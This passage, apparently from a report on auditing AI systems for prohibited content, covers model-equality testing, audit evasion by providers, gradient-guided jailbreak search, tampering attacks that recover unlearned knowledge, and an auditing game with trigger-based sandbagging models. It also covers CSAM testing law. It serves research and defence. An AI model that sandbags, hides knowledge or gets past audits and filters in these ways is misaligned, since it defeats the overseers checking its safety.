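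A realistic unannounced test might therefore have 5,000 queries. If none produces a violation, the test supports an upper bound of 6 violations per 10,000 queries, a thousand times higher than the bound from five million queries. It can reveal that a provider gives the public a much worse system, but not that the public system lets through one extra violation in every 100,000 queries.

Fixed version names help auditors say exactly what they tested. Some names include a date, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", while names ending in "latest" refer to whatever the provider is currently serving. But a dated name normally identifies only the model, so the provider could change a filter without changing the name. The auditor also has to trust that the name is accurate.

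### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Statistical tests offer a partial check on that trust. An endpoint is an address to which programs send queries. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from an endpoint with answers from a reference copy of the model. In their main experiments, they asked for continuations of 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten answers to each from both sources. For every pair of answers to the same passage, they counted the positions at which the two had the same token. The test statistic is

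*D* = *R* + *E* − 2*B*

where *R* is the average number of matches between two reference answers, *E* is the average between two endpoint answers, and *B* is the average between one of each. Suppose that *R* and *E* are both 12 and *B* is 9. Then *D* is 6, whereas it would be about zero if both sources used the same model. To decide whether 6 is too large to be chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with two sets of answers that both come from the reference model.

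With ten answers per passage, the test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting changes such as heavy compression of the model or a hidden watermark in its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per test. They found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had released, and that some differed from those weights as much as an entirely different model would.

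A mismatch may be harmless, because providers run the same model on different hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this variation. All 26 endpoints tested that served the advertised model passed, and a few hundred requests costing cents were enough to detect a provider that substituted another model 10 percent of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because a provider could reroute suspicious ones to the correct model.

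Developers of closed models don't release their weights, but an auditor can save answers during the audit and compare them with later ones. A match is only weak evidence that the safeguards are unchanged. If the comparison uses continuations of Wikipedia passages, for example, a provider could remove its filter for weapons recipes without affecting the result. The test could also fail to detect a different model that answers 1 percent of requests. In that case, up to 1 percent of the public's requests could produce violations even if the audited model never produces one.

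### Checking an image generator from its pictures

*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) describes a different approach for image generators. After a generator passes an audit, the auditor collects 100,000 of its images and trains a detector to recognize the faint patterns it leaves in small patches of each picture. The auditor also trains the detector to reject slightly altered patches. The auditor then uses 10,000 more images to set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags about 1 percent of images from the audited generator. Later, the auditor can use the detector to check a single image from the public service.

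| What the provider does after the audit | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 1% |
| Switches to a different family of generator | 99% |
| Switches to another version of Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| Halves the number of steps Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses to refine an image | 81% |

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is too high for checking millions of images. At 0.1 percent, the detector catches only 62 percent of images from another Stable Diffusion version, but averaging its scores over five images raises this to 98 percent. This works if all five come from the substituted version, but a provider that substitutes only an occasional image would dilute the average.

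FARE depends on the provider's honesty at the start, because a detector trained on images from the wrong generator would certify that generator. It also treats any change to the generator as a breach, even a harmless one. Yao and Juarez haven't tested it on a commercial API, where nobody outside the company can confirm which version is running. If the provider stopped blocking requests for sexual images but kept the same generator, those images would probably still pass, because they would carry the same patterns.

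### Cryptographic proof

A provider can use cryptography to prove which model produced an answer without revealing the weights. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that a model with those weights computed the answer from the given input. Anyone can check the proof, and faking one is computationally infeasible.

The obstacle is the time it takes to compute the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. At that rate, proofs for five million predictions would take one machine 390 years, and a chatbot uses a far larger model and makes a separate prediction for every token of its answer. Newer methods are much faster, but proving every answer from a leading chatbot is still impractical. A provider could instead commit to all its answers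 and prove a random sample chosen by the auditor. At 41 minutes each, 1,000 proofs would take 28 days.

A cheaper option is hardware attestation, in which a secure processor signs a record of the software it has loaded, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker. With either method, a proof that covers only the model doesn't show that the filters were switched on, so the proof would have to cover the filters too. The proofs also have to cover answers to the public, or the provider could run the certified model only for auditors.

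### How long a result stays valid

Strictly speaking, a result applies only until the first change that could affect the answers. If a system changes about once a month at unpredictable times, the chance that it is still the same is about 37 percent one month after the test and 5 percent after three months. The system may also change during the audit, since five million queries take 58 days at the one query per second assumed earlier. To finish within a week, the auditor needs to send more than eight queries per second.

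Even a small update can greatly weaken an old audit result. If the update turns a share *d* of harmless answers into violations, the new violation rate is at most the old rate plus *d*. If the auditor can show only that *d* is below 1 in 10,000, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 6 in 10 million to about 1 in 10,000, almost 170 times as high. Restoring the original bound takes a new audit of about the same size, as it does after a patch. At the price assumed earlier, repeating a test of five million single messages every month costs $300,000 a year for one topic.

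Smaller tests can run continuously and show when a full audit is needed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a website that tracks how often moderation systems flag content in different categories. An auditor could do the same with a fixed sample of adversarial queries and every attack that has worked before. Such tests can be cheap, as the Canadian audit spent about $42 on API access, plus the use of a university's hardware. But even if 3,000 queries a month produce no prohibited content, they support an upper bound of only 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, so monitoring on this scale detects only large changes in safety.

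Some events should trigger a full retest without waiting for the monitoring results:

- The developer releases a new model, or changes the filters, the standing instructions or the rules for choosing which model answers.
- The system gains an ability that the audit didn't cover, such as image generation, memory or web search.
- The company offers the system in a new language, or to a new age group.
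- An endpoint test finds a mismatch, or announced and unannounced accounts get clearly different answers.
- Someone publishes an attack that works on this system or a similar one.

An outside auditor won't see most changes to filters or routing, so the developer has to agree to report them. The audit report can then state which version it covers and that the result lapses when that version changes. It can also set a date after which the result lapses anyway, in case the developer fails to report a change.

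## What access to weights, training data and records adds

An outside auditor who already relies on the developer to report changes could also ask for the model's weights, its training data, logs of real conversations and internal documents. Researchers disagree about how much of this an audit needs, and developers have reasons to share as little as possible.

### The dispute over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out, as Dijkstra also argued. An auditor with only black-box access also can't study the filters separately from the model or trace a failure to its cause. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, plus "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

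Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least to be able to query the finished model. Training data isn't enough, because the same data can produce very different models depending on how the developer trains them. Descriptions of the training method or the network's design don't settle how the finished model behaves either. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and the same test works on any model design. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. With access to the weights, an auditor could also inspect every part.

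Cen and Alur say that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs but not always enough, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. They differ on how much more access to ask for. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work on many systems can't be tailored to each one. Black-box results can differ from how a system behaves in practice if the provider gives auditors a different version or the model recognizes the test, so Cen and Alur go too far in saying that the two are guaranteed to match.

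Cen and Alur also point out that the auditor's starting assumption affects what a developer will disclose. If a system passes unless the auditor finds a violation, the developer gains by revealing as little as possible, whereas a developer that must show compliance to pass has a reason to supply evidence.

Developers object on grounds of security and trade secrets. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave "input/output auditing" as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. The security objection is stronger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that leaked details of a filter would help attackers, a dishonest evaluator could misuse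 a version of the model that never refuses, and token probabilities can reveal the size of a network. They add that evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another.

Other industries have ways to reduce such risks. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. They also suggest that a company's own staff may be a greater danger to its secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. An auditor can work at the developer's offices, or run tests on the weights through an interface that prevents copying. But the interface needs supervision, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of seemingly harmless outputs.

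Deeper access is of little use to auditors without time to use it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

### Using the weights to search for queries

An auditor who has the weights can make an automated search much more efficient. The auditor takes a forbidden request and chooses an opening for the model's reply that would signal compliance, such as "Sure, here are the steps". The software adds random tokens to the request and computes a gradient, which estimates how replacing each added token would change the probability of that opening. It tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats, often hundreds of times.

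This search produces a query, often partly gibberish, that makes the model more likely to comply. It can make progress even when every visible answer is the same one-line refusal, because the probabilities behind the refusal still change. In the earlier example with 40 features, an attacker who saw only identical refusals might need a trillion queries. An auditor with the weights could find the right combination in about 40 steps if each correct setting slightly raised the probability of compliance.

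A successful query proves the existence claim for the model, and for the whole system if it also gets past the filters. A failed search provides some support for the attacker claim, because it is one failed campaign by an unusually well-equipped attacker. Attackers can benefit from gradients even when a model's weights are secret, by developing queries on an open-weight model and sending them to the closed one. Casper and colleagues say this worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

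A search guided by gradients can fail because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while text changes by at least a whole token at a time. It also fails if no signal leads toward the weakness, as with a cryptographic backdoor. Access to the weights allows most of the certification methods described earlier, but neither those methods nor a search for queries directly shows whether a model lacks an ability.

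### Does the model refuse, or is it unable?

A model may refuse to give a nerve agent recipe that it has learned, or it may never have learned one. The auditor's queries produce no recipe in either case. The difference matters because a new jailbreak or a leaked copy of the weights can defeat a refusal, but neither supplies information that the model never learned.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can often show whether a model lacks prohibited knowledge or has it but doesn't reveal it. The auditor trains a copy of the model on a few examples of compliance, or on text about the subject, and then repeats the forbidden requests. If the copy gives correct answers that weren't in the added training data, the original model almost certainly had the knowledge already.

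In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The study covered eight "unlearning" methods, which are designed to remove unwanted knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers attacked each version with five methods that search for inputs and six that alter the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows the share of multiple-choice biology questions that some of the versions answered correctly; guessing would give about 25 percent.

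| Version | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who used only the input attacks would conclude that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge. Those attacks, two of which used gradients, raised the score by only 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. The version in the last row resisted best, but its writing was often not fluent.

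Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of what unseen inputs could draw out of a model. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. On 60 versions, fine-tuning also did at least as well as an input attack that the UK AI Security Institute supplied and kept secret from the researchers outside the institute. If fine-tuning can't recover a recipe, an auditor has reason to expect that prompts won't either, which supports the attacker claim.

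This pattern is useful but isn't a mathematical bound. The second comparison had five exceptions, and all 65 versions came from one small model. Fine-tuning can also greatly overestimate what someone using a chatbot could obtain. For representation rerouting, it recovered 20 times as much as the best input attack.

Auditors who fine-tune an open-weight model measure the risk directly, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. *TamperBench* (2026), which offers a standard set of tampering tests, points out that leading open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones.

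### Models that perform below their ability

A model might also appear incapable by giving wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. Its game drew on one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which audit teams with different levels of access looked for a hidden objective, not for prohibited content.

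One team prepared five models for a second team to audit. Two were sandbaggers, meaning they imitated a weaker model unless the input contained a secret trigger. One did this on many tasks and the other only on hacking tasks. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make auditors suspicious. The second team had the weights and 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, but at first couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, and the only model it considered fit for release was a sandbagger.

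With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. The same training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

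Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for an auditor who wants to know what a model can do. But training the models on other tasks, or training them not to refuse, was ineffective. If the same held for weapons recipes, the auditor might need part of a real recipe as the training example, which few auditors should have.

The experiment involved only one team of auditors, and both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with deliberately installed triggers may be easier to restore than models that learn to sandbag another way.

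### Did the model ever learn it?

Inspecting the training data can give a reason to expect that a model lacks an ability. If no document explained how to make a certain poison, the model can't have memorized the instructions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well removing such documents works as a safeguard. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of some. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was a little over 8 percent of the main training set.

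The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the biology questions, they scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They largely resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

This result also helps an auditor interpret other fine-tuning tests. Any capable model will learn a subject with enough training, so the auditor has to distinguish recovering old knowledge from teaching new knowledge. A filtered model can serve as a control. If it learns very little in thousands of fine-tuning steps, a similar model that answers correctly after 16 steps probably had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

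An attack may be cheap even if a model resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Those steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble finding good training text. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, and it contains only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons information.

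The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A chatbot with web search could likewise use information it finds online, although its user could find that information too. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful subjects, made the filtered models worse at using the abstract. But none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

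Evidence that a model never learned a recipe therefore supports the attacker claim, at least for attackers who can't supply the missing information themselves. It doesn't support the impossibility claim, because a model that can copy text can repeat a recipe pasted into the prompt.

Filtering also works better for some kinds of prohibited content than for others. A recipe depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, but a model can write insults or threats without any specialized knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes less resistant to certain attacks. They suspect that filtering can prevent a model from learning specific knowledge, but not from developing a tendency such as toxicity. An auditor therefore can't expect a developer to show that a general chatbot is unable to produce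 hate speech.

An outside auditor usually has to judge a filter that someone else applied. Suppose a collection of 500 million documents originally included 1,000 that explain a crucial step, and the filter removed 99 percent of them. An auditor who read 10,000 of the remaining documents at random would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding one of the ten the filter missed. Searching for relevant terms would work much better, but could miss documents that use other languages or unusual names. A capable model might also work out the missing step from ordinary chemistry. Data inspection is therefore most convincing when a fine-tuning test confirms that the model lacks the knowledge.

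### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to try to work out what it represents. One common tool is a linear probe. The auditor runs the model on texts that involve a concept and texts that don't, records the internal activity, and trains the probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two sets apart. The probe can then score how strongly the concept is present when the model processes new text.

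Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to each user's politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of sample answers.

This reasoning is harder to apply to prohibited content. A model has to recognize requests about nerve agents in order to refuse them, so a probe may find the concept even in a model that contains no recipe. A probe may also find nothing because it examined the wrong part of the network, or because the model represents the concept in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. To distinguish refusal from inability, an auditor would have to know how the specific knowledge would appear inside the network if it were there. O'Brien and colleagues say that little research has examined how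 deep ignorance differs internally from knowledge that training has only suppressed.

In the sandbagging game, probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks and were more effective than reading its answers. But double negatives also set the probes off, and the auditors didn't trust the results enough to rely on them. For now, probes are most useful for suggesting which queries or fine-tuning tests to try next, since a suggested query can prove the existence claim when a probe's score alone can't. Methods that examine weights without generating anything matter most for child abuse imagery, because auditors often can't lawfully produce it.

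### Sampling real conversations

To measure how often the public receives prohibited content, an auditor needs the developer's logs, because invented queries can't establish a rate for actual use. The auditor grades a random sample of the logged answers and calculates the share that are violations.

New York City applies a similar principle to automated hiring tools. As Cen and Alur explain, the city requires bias audits to rely on data from a tool's actual use, and allows test data only when there isn't enough data from actual use.

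If a service gives a billion answers a day and a random sample of five million contains no violations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 600 violations a day. The auditor can learn more by separately sampling the answers that the developer's filters flagged and those they didn't. Suppose the filters flag a million answers a day without blocking them. The auditor checks 100,000 of these and a million of the others, and finds no violations in either group. The upper bound is about 30 violations a day among the flagged answers and about 3,000 among the rest. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the unflagged answers, where the auditor's grader may miss violations for the same reasons the filters did.

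Logs include only attacks that someone has already tried, and the auditor can count only those that a grader recognizes. A low violation rate in past traffic therefore doesn't show that a new attack would fail. A model awaiting release has no public traffic, and an older model's logs come from a different system. Some conversations may be missing because the developer agreed not to store them. Privacy law can also limit what outsiders may read.

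The auditor also has to know that the logs are complete, because a developer could leave out an entire product or remove embarrassing conversations. The auditor should therefore choose the sample and compare the logs with other company records.

### Checking the developer's procedures

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate result for one product can be misleading about the rest. For example, a version for business customers might have weaker safeguards.

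To check a company's procedures, the auditor reviews documents, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests. The auditor then judges whether the company ran the tests it reported, followed its own release rules and gave the public the version it had tested. That judgment affects how far the other evidence can be trusted, but it doesn't establish any of the four claims.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusions. They consider the cost estimates highly uncertain.

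| Level | What the auditor receives | Duration and estimated cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions, token probabilities, and the ability to switch off filters | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; intentional concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Some access to internals, samples of training and testing logs, and the ability to remove all safeguards | Several months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
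| 3. High | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions | Several years; several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Even level 1 gives the auditor more than ordinary black-box access, because it includes token probabilities and control over the filters. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

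A higher level gives more assurance that the company isn't mistaken or lying, but a limited test still can't prove that a model is safe. Even if an auditor at level 4 confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's test of five million queries found no violations, the usual limits of a clean result would apply.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't specify how much access outside evaluators get. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign must commission independent evaluations unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the code's text, as given in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an independent evaluator can't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. For risk assessment, the code also generally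 treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model. A company that assessed only its filtered chatbot would therefore leave out versions that could reveal abilities hidden by refusals.

The code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think these standards currently correspond to black-box, partial and full access to the model, with more technical information at each step. On that reading, a company could sometimes comply by allowing only queries, which Charnock and colleagues suggest for minor updates and low-risk models. They suggest full access for models that are a major advance in capability.

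Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request access to a model for evaluation and to fine its provider up to 3 percent of global annual turnover. The Commission says it will usually try technical discussions first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If those means include fine-tuning, the experts could test whether a closed model lacks a dangerous ability or only refuses to use it, even if its developer never invited outside auditors.

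## Auditing for content that is illegal to generate

An outside auditor may be unable to test lawfully whether a model generates sexual images of children, even with ordinary queries, let alone fine-tuning. In many countries, making such an image is a crime whatever the maker's motive, and an AI-generated image can count. An auditor who sends a million queries seeking these images therefore risks prosecution, especially if the model produces any, whereas sending as many queries about nerve agents risks a banned account.

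The law affects nearly every step of the audit. A confirmed violation is an illegal image, so the auditor has to possess it to keep it as evidence, show it to someone to get a second opinion, and make another to reproduce the result. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026) points out that attempting to generate this material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, regardless of intent or success, so even an audit that finds no violations may involve a crime. A positive control, which would be a model known to produce abuse images, would be even harder to justify.

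The US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation received 67,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before.

### US law

Federal law counts a sexually explicit computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real child. Section 2252A of the criminal code offers a defense to someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. That might protect a researcher who got such an image by accident, but it applies to possession, not production. It would also be little use in a large audit, because five million queries at a violation rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 50 images.

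No federal law protects companies or researchers who test models for this material, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has called on Congress to create a safe harbor for responsible testing. In an opinion article summarized by Newser, she compares the lack of protection to cybersecurity, where the Justice Department did not protect good-faith researchers until 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

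Congress has considered several related bills, but their protections don't cover outside auditors. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* reports that a bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would protect companies that follow new guidelines for screening their training data. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes a bill to protect cloud companies that store abuse material for law enforcement agencies. In June 2026, two senators moved to add a group of child safety bills to the annual defense bill. MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) describes new liability for people who create or spread abuse material and for companies that host it, but no protection for testers. An American auditor who tested a model directly would therefore depend on prosecutors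 choosing not to bring charges.

### The UK's testing defense

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI can produce child abuse images, or at significant legal risk if they try. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025), a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, noted that testers could commit an offense by creating one by accident.

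In November 2025, the UK government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* said the law aimed to ensure that AI models "cannot be misused" to make such images. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* also described a plan to let companies and charities test AI tools "to make sure they cannot create" the images. This is the impossibility claim, which no amount of testing can establish.

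The Crime and Policing Bill received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 of the Act covers two kinds of test. A tester may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether the technology "may be used" to create it. The second kind tests the existence claim, which a single image would prove.

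Section 112 lists the offenses to which the defense can apply. They include making, possessing and distributing indecent images of children, and several offenses involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

The defense will protect only people whom the Secretary of State, a government minister, has authorized. The government has named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates, and its memorandum allows for officials to do the testing too. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK AI Security Institute says it expects a "small number of organisations" to be authorized. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorization, and testers who break the conditions could be fined. The institute and the Home Office plan to consult experts on preventing leaks and protecting researchers' wellbeing.

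Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only lets the minister create the defense through regulations, which Parliament has to approve. The government had apparently made none by late August, and nobody can rely on the defense until it does.

Even with regulations in place, outsiders will have trouble checking the results. An authorized tester can publish the number of queries and violations but not the images, and other researchers can't repeat the test without authorization of their own. The defense also covers only British offenses, so if a tester in London queries a model on servers in Virginia, US law may still apply to the tester and the company.

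The Act also creates an offense of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offense was not yet in force in late August. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet on the new law, explains that the testing defense could let organizations possess such generators to test them. Once the offense takes effect, an authorized auditor could then keep one as a positive control without committing a crime.

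For sexual images of adults, the Act sets a standard that a developer can realistically meet. Making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images has been an offense since June 29, but a developer has a defense if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use without the subject's consent. A well-designed query audit could be evidence of such steps.

### A US bill and the four claims

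In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, or SAFE AI Act, which covers models that generate realistic images or video. The bill would direct NIST to begin developing performance benchmarks within 90 days and set up a voluntary test program for vendors within 180 days.

| Provision | Closest claim | Relevant evidence |
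|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies may not use a model if a federal court finds that it has generated child pornography | Existence | One confirmed image |
| NIST sets benchmarks and offers voluntary tests | Rate | Results on a named set of queries |
| Victims can sue a developer whose technical controls were not "sufficiently robust" | Attacker | The effort needed to defeat the controls |
| A technical control is one "to prevent the ability" of any public version to generate child pornography | Impossibility | None that testing can supply |

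Under the first provision, a court's finding about a single image would count equally against a model that produces such an image once in ten billion answers and a model that produces one once in ten, although the vendor might get a chance to fix the problem. Few models may ever face such a finding, because someone has to bring a case first. An agency can also reject a model that doesn't comply with NIST's existing guidance on generative AI.

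Read literally, the definition of a technical control would exclude every safeguard now in use, because none can remove with certainty a general image model's ability to generate the prohibited content. A court might instead read "to prevent" as describing the control's purpose. The phrase "sufficiently robust" supports this reading, since it would be unnecessary if every control had to work perfectly. But the bill doesn't set a maximum violation rate or specify the attacker's budget a control must withstand, so a developer facing damages of $50,000 per case would not know how robust a control must be.

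The bill also contains no exemption for testers, so a vendor that ran a realistic benchmark could commit the crime it is meant to help prevent. Unless Congress added a safe harbor, NIST would have to design tests that can't produce an illegal image. Another provision bans offering products to the public that are primarily designed and promoted for defeating technical controls. It is aimed at people who sell tools for abuse, but a company that advertises an automated jailbreaking tool to auditors might also have to defend itself in court.

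### Testing without making the images

Most developers have had to rely on what the UK AI Security Institute calls "indirect and imperfect methods". One is to test only the safeguards. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, from the industry group the Tech Coalition, lists a system's failure to block harmful requests among the things testers may look for. A developer could disconnect the image generator and send requests to the input filter alone, so that no image can result.

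Such a test can support a rate claim. If the filter blocks all five million requests drawn at random from a named source, the upper confidence bound of 6 in 10 million applies to the whole system for that source, because the system can't produce an image unless a request gets past the filter. No one has to make, grade or store an image. But if the filter lets 500 requests through, the auditor can't find out whether the generator would have refused them. The developer would also need legal advice in each country on whether sending such requests counts as an attempted offence.

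Auditors can also test lawful content that is close to the prohibited category, such as sexual images of adults. If a system's policy is to block all sexual images and it produces none of adults during testing, that is useful evidence, because the same block would have to fail before the system could produce an abuse image. If the policy allows adult content, the safeguard depends on estimating how old a person looks, and a test with adult subjects reveals little about how accurate those estimates are.

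An auditor could test the safeguard's age judgment separately by giving it ordinary photographs of clothed people whose ages are known. If it mistakes 5 percent of 16-year-olds for adults, it is too weak to rely on. A lower error rate would be encouraging, but the safeguard may be less accurate on generated pictures than on real photographs.

### Why clean training data is not enough

Another indirect method is to check whether the training data contains abuse images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected cases in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images with captions. Developers had used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, took it down, then released a cleaned version in 2024.

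The suspected cases made up about 1 in 1.8 million entries, so an auditor who checked a random million would have had only a 42 percent chance of including at least one. Thiel relied largely on software that compares images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. This is much more efficient than checking at random and spares people from looking at the material, but it can't recognize an abuse image that isn't already in a database.

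Even a perfect search of the training data wouldn't show that a model can't produce abuse images. An image generator can draw an astronaut riding a horse without having seen such a picture, because it has learned what each looks like and can combine them. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ana-Maria Cretu and others as evidence that this ability keeps data filtering from being fully effective.

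The problem is less severe for a weapons recipe, which depends on specific facts that filtering can remove. To prevent an image model from combining lawful concepts into illegal images, a developer would have to remove one of those concepts, for instance by excluding all sexual images from the training data. That would be stronger evidence that the model can't generate the illegal images than removing only the illegal images from the data. But if the weights are public, someone can train the missing concept back in. The UK AI Security Institute warns that, for this kind of reason, checking base models before release can't fully prevent misuse.

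When testing for other dangerous abilities, an auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model to find out whether it lacks the ability or only refuses to use it. Testing for abuse images this way would require training on illegal images, and if the fine-tuning worked, the auditor would have created a model that generates them.

### Reading a model's response to noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a method that addresses a narrower problem without generating any images. People often customize an open-weight image generator with a LoRA, a small file of changes to the model's weights. A LoRA might make the generator imitate a painter or draw a particular person. Offenders also make LoRAs, sometimes to produce images of a specific child. Platforms that host LoRAs need to find the harmful ones before other people download them. One platform, CivitAI, has reported that hundreds of thousands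 of new LoRAs were trained in a single month.

An image generator starts with random noise and removes some of it in each of a series of steps until a picture remains. In Gaussian probing, the auditor uses the same process but records only what happens inside the network.

1. Attach the add-on to its base model.
2. Feed the model random noise, with no text prompt.
3. Run the usual steps and record the activity in a few chosen layers, but never convert the result into a picture.
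4. Average the recordings over the steps, then repeat with fresh noise and average over all the samples.
5. Give the averages to a simple classifier trained on add-ons that people have already labeled.

For an add-on Δ and *m* noise samples, the result is

Φ(Δ) = (1/*m*) × Σ *H*(Δ, *ν*ⱼ)

where *ν*ⱼ is one sample of noise and *H* is the model's internal activity on it, averaged over the steps. If the generator takes 20 steps, 512 samples require 10,240 passes through the network.

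A simpler approach would be to train the classifier on the add-on's weights. But some changes to the weights barely affect what the model does, and a classifier that looks only at weights can't tell which ones matter. For small changes, the shift in the model's activity is approximately

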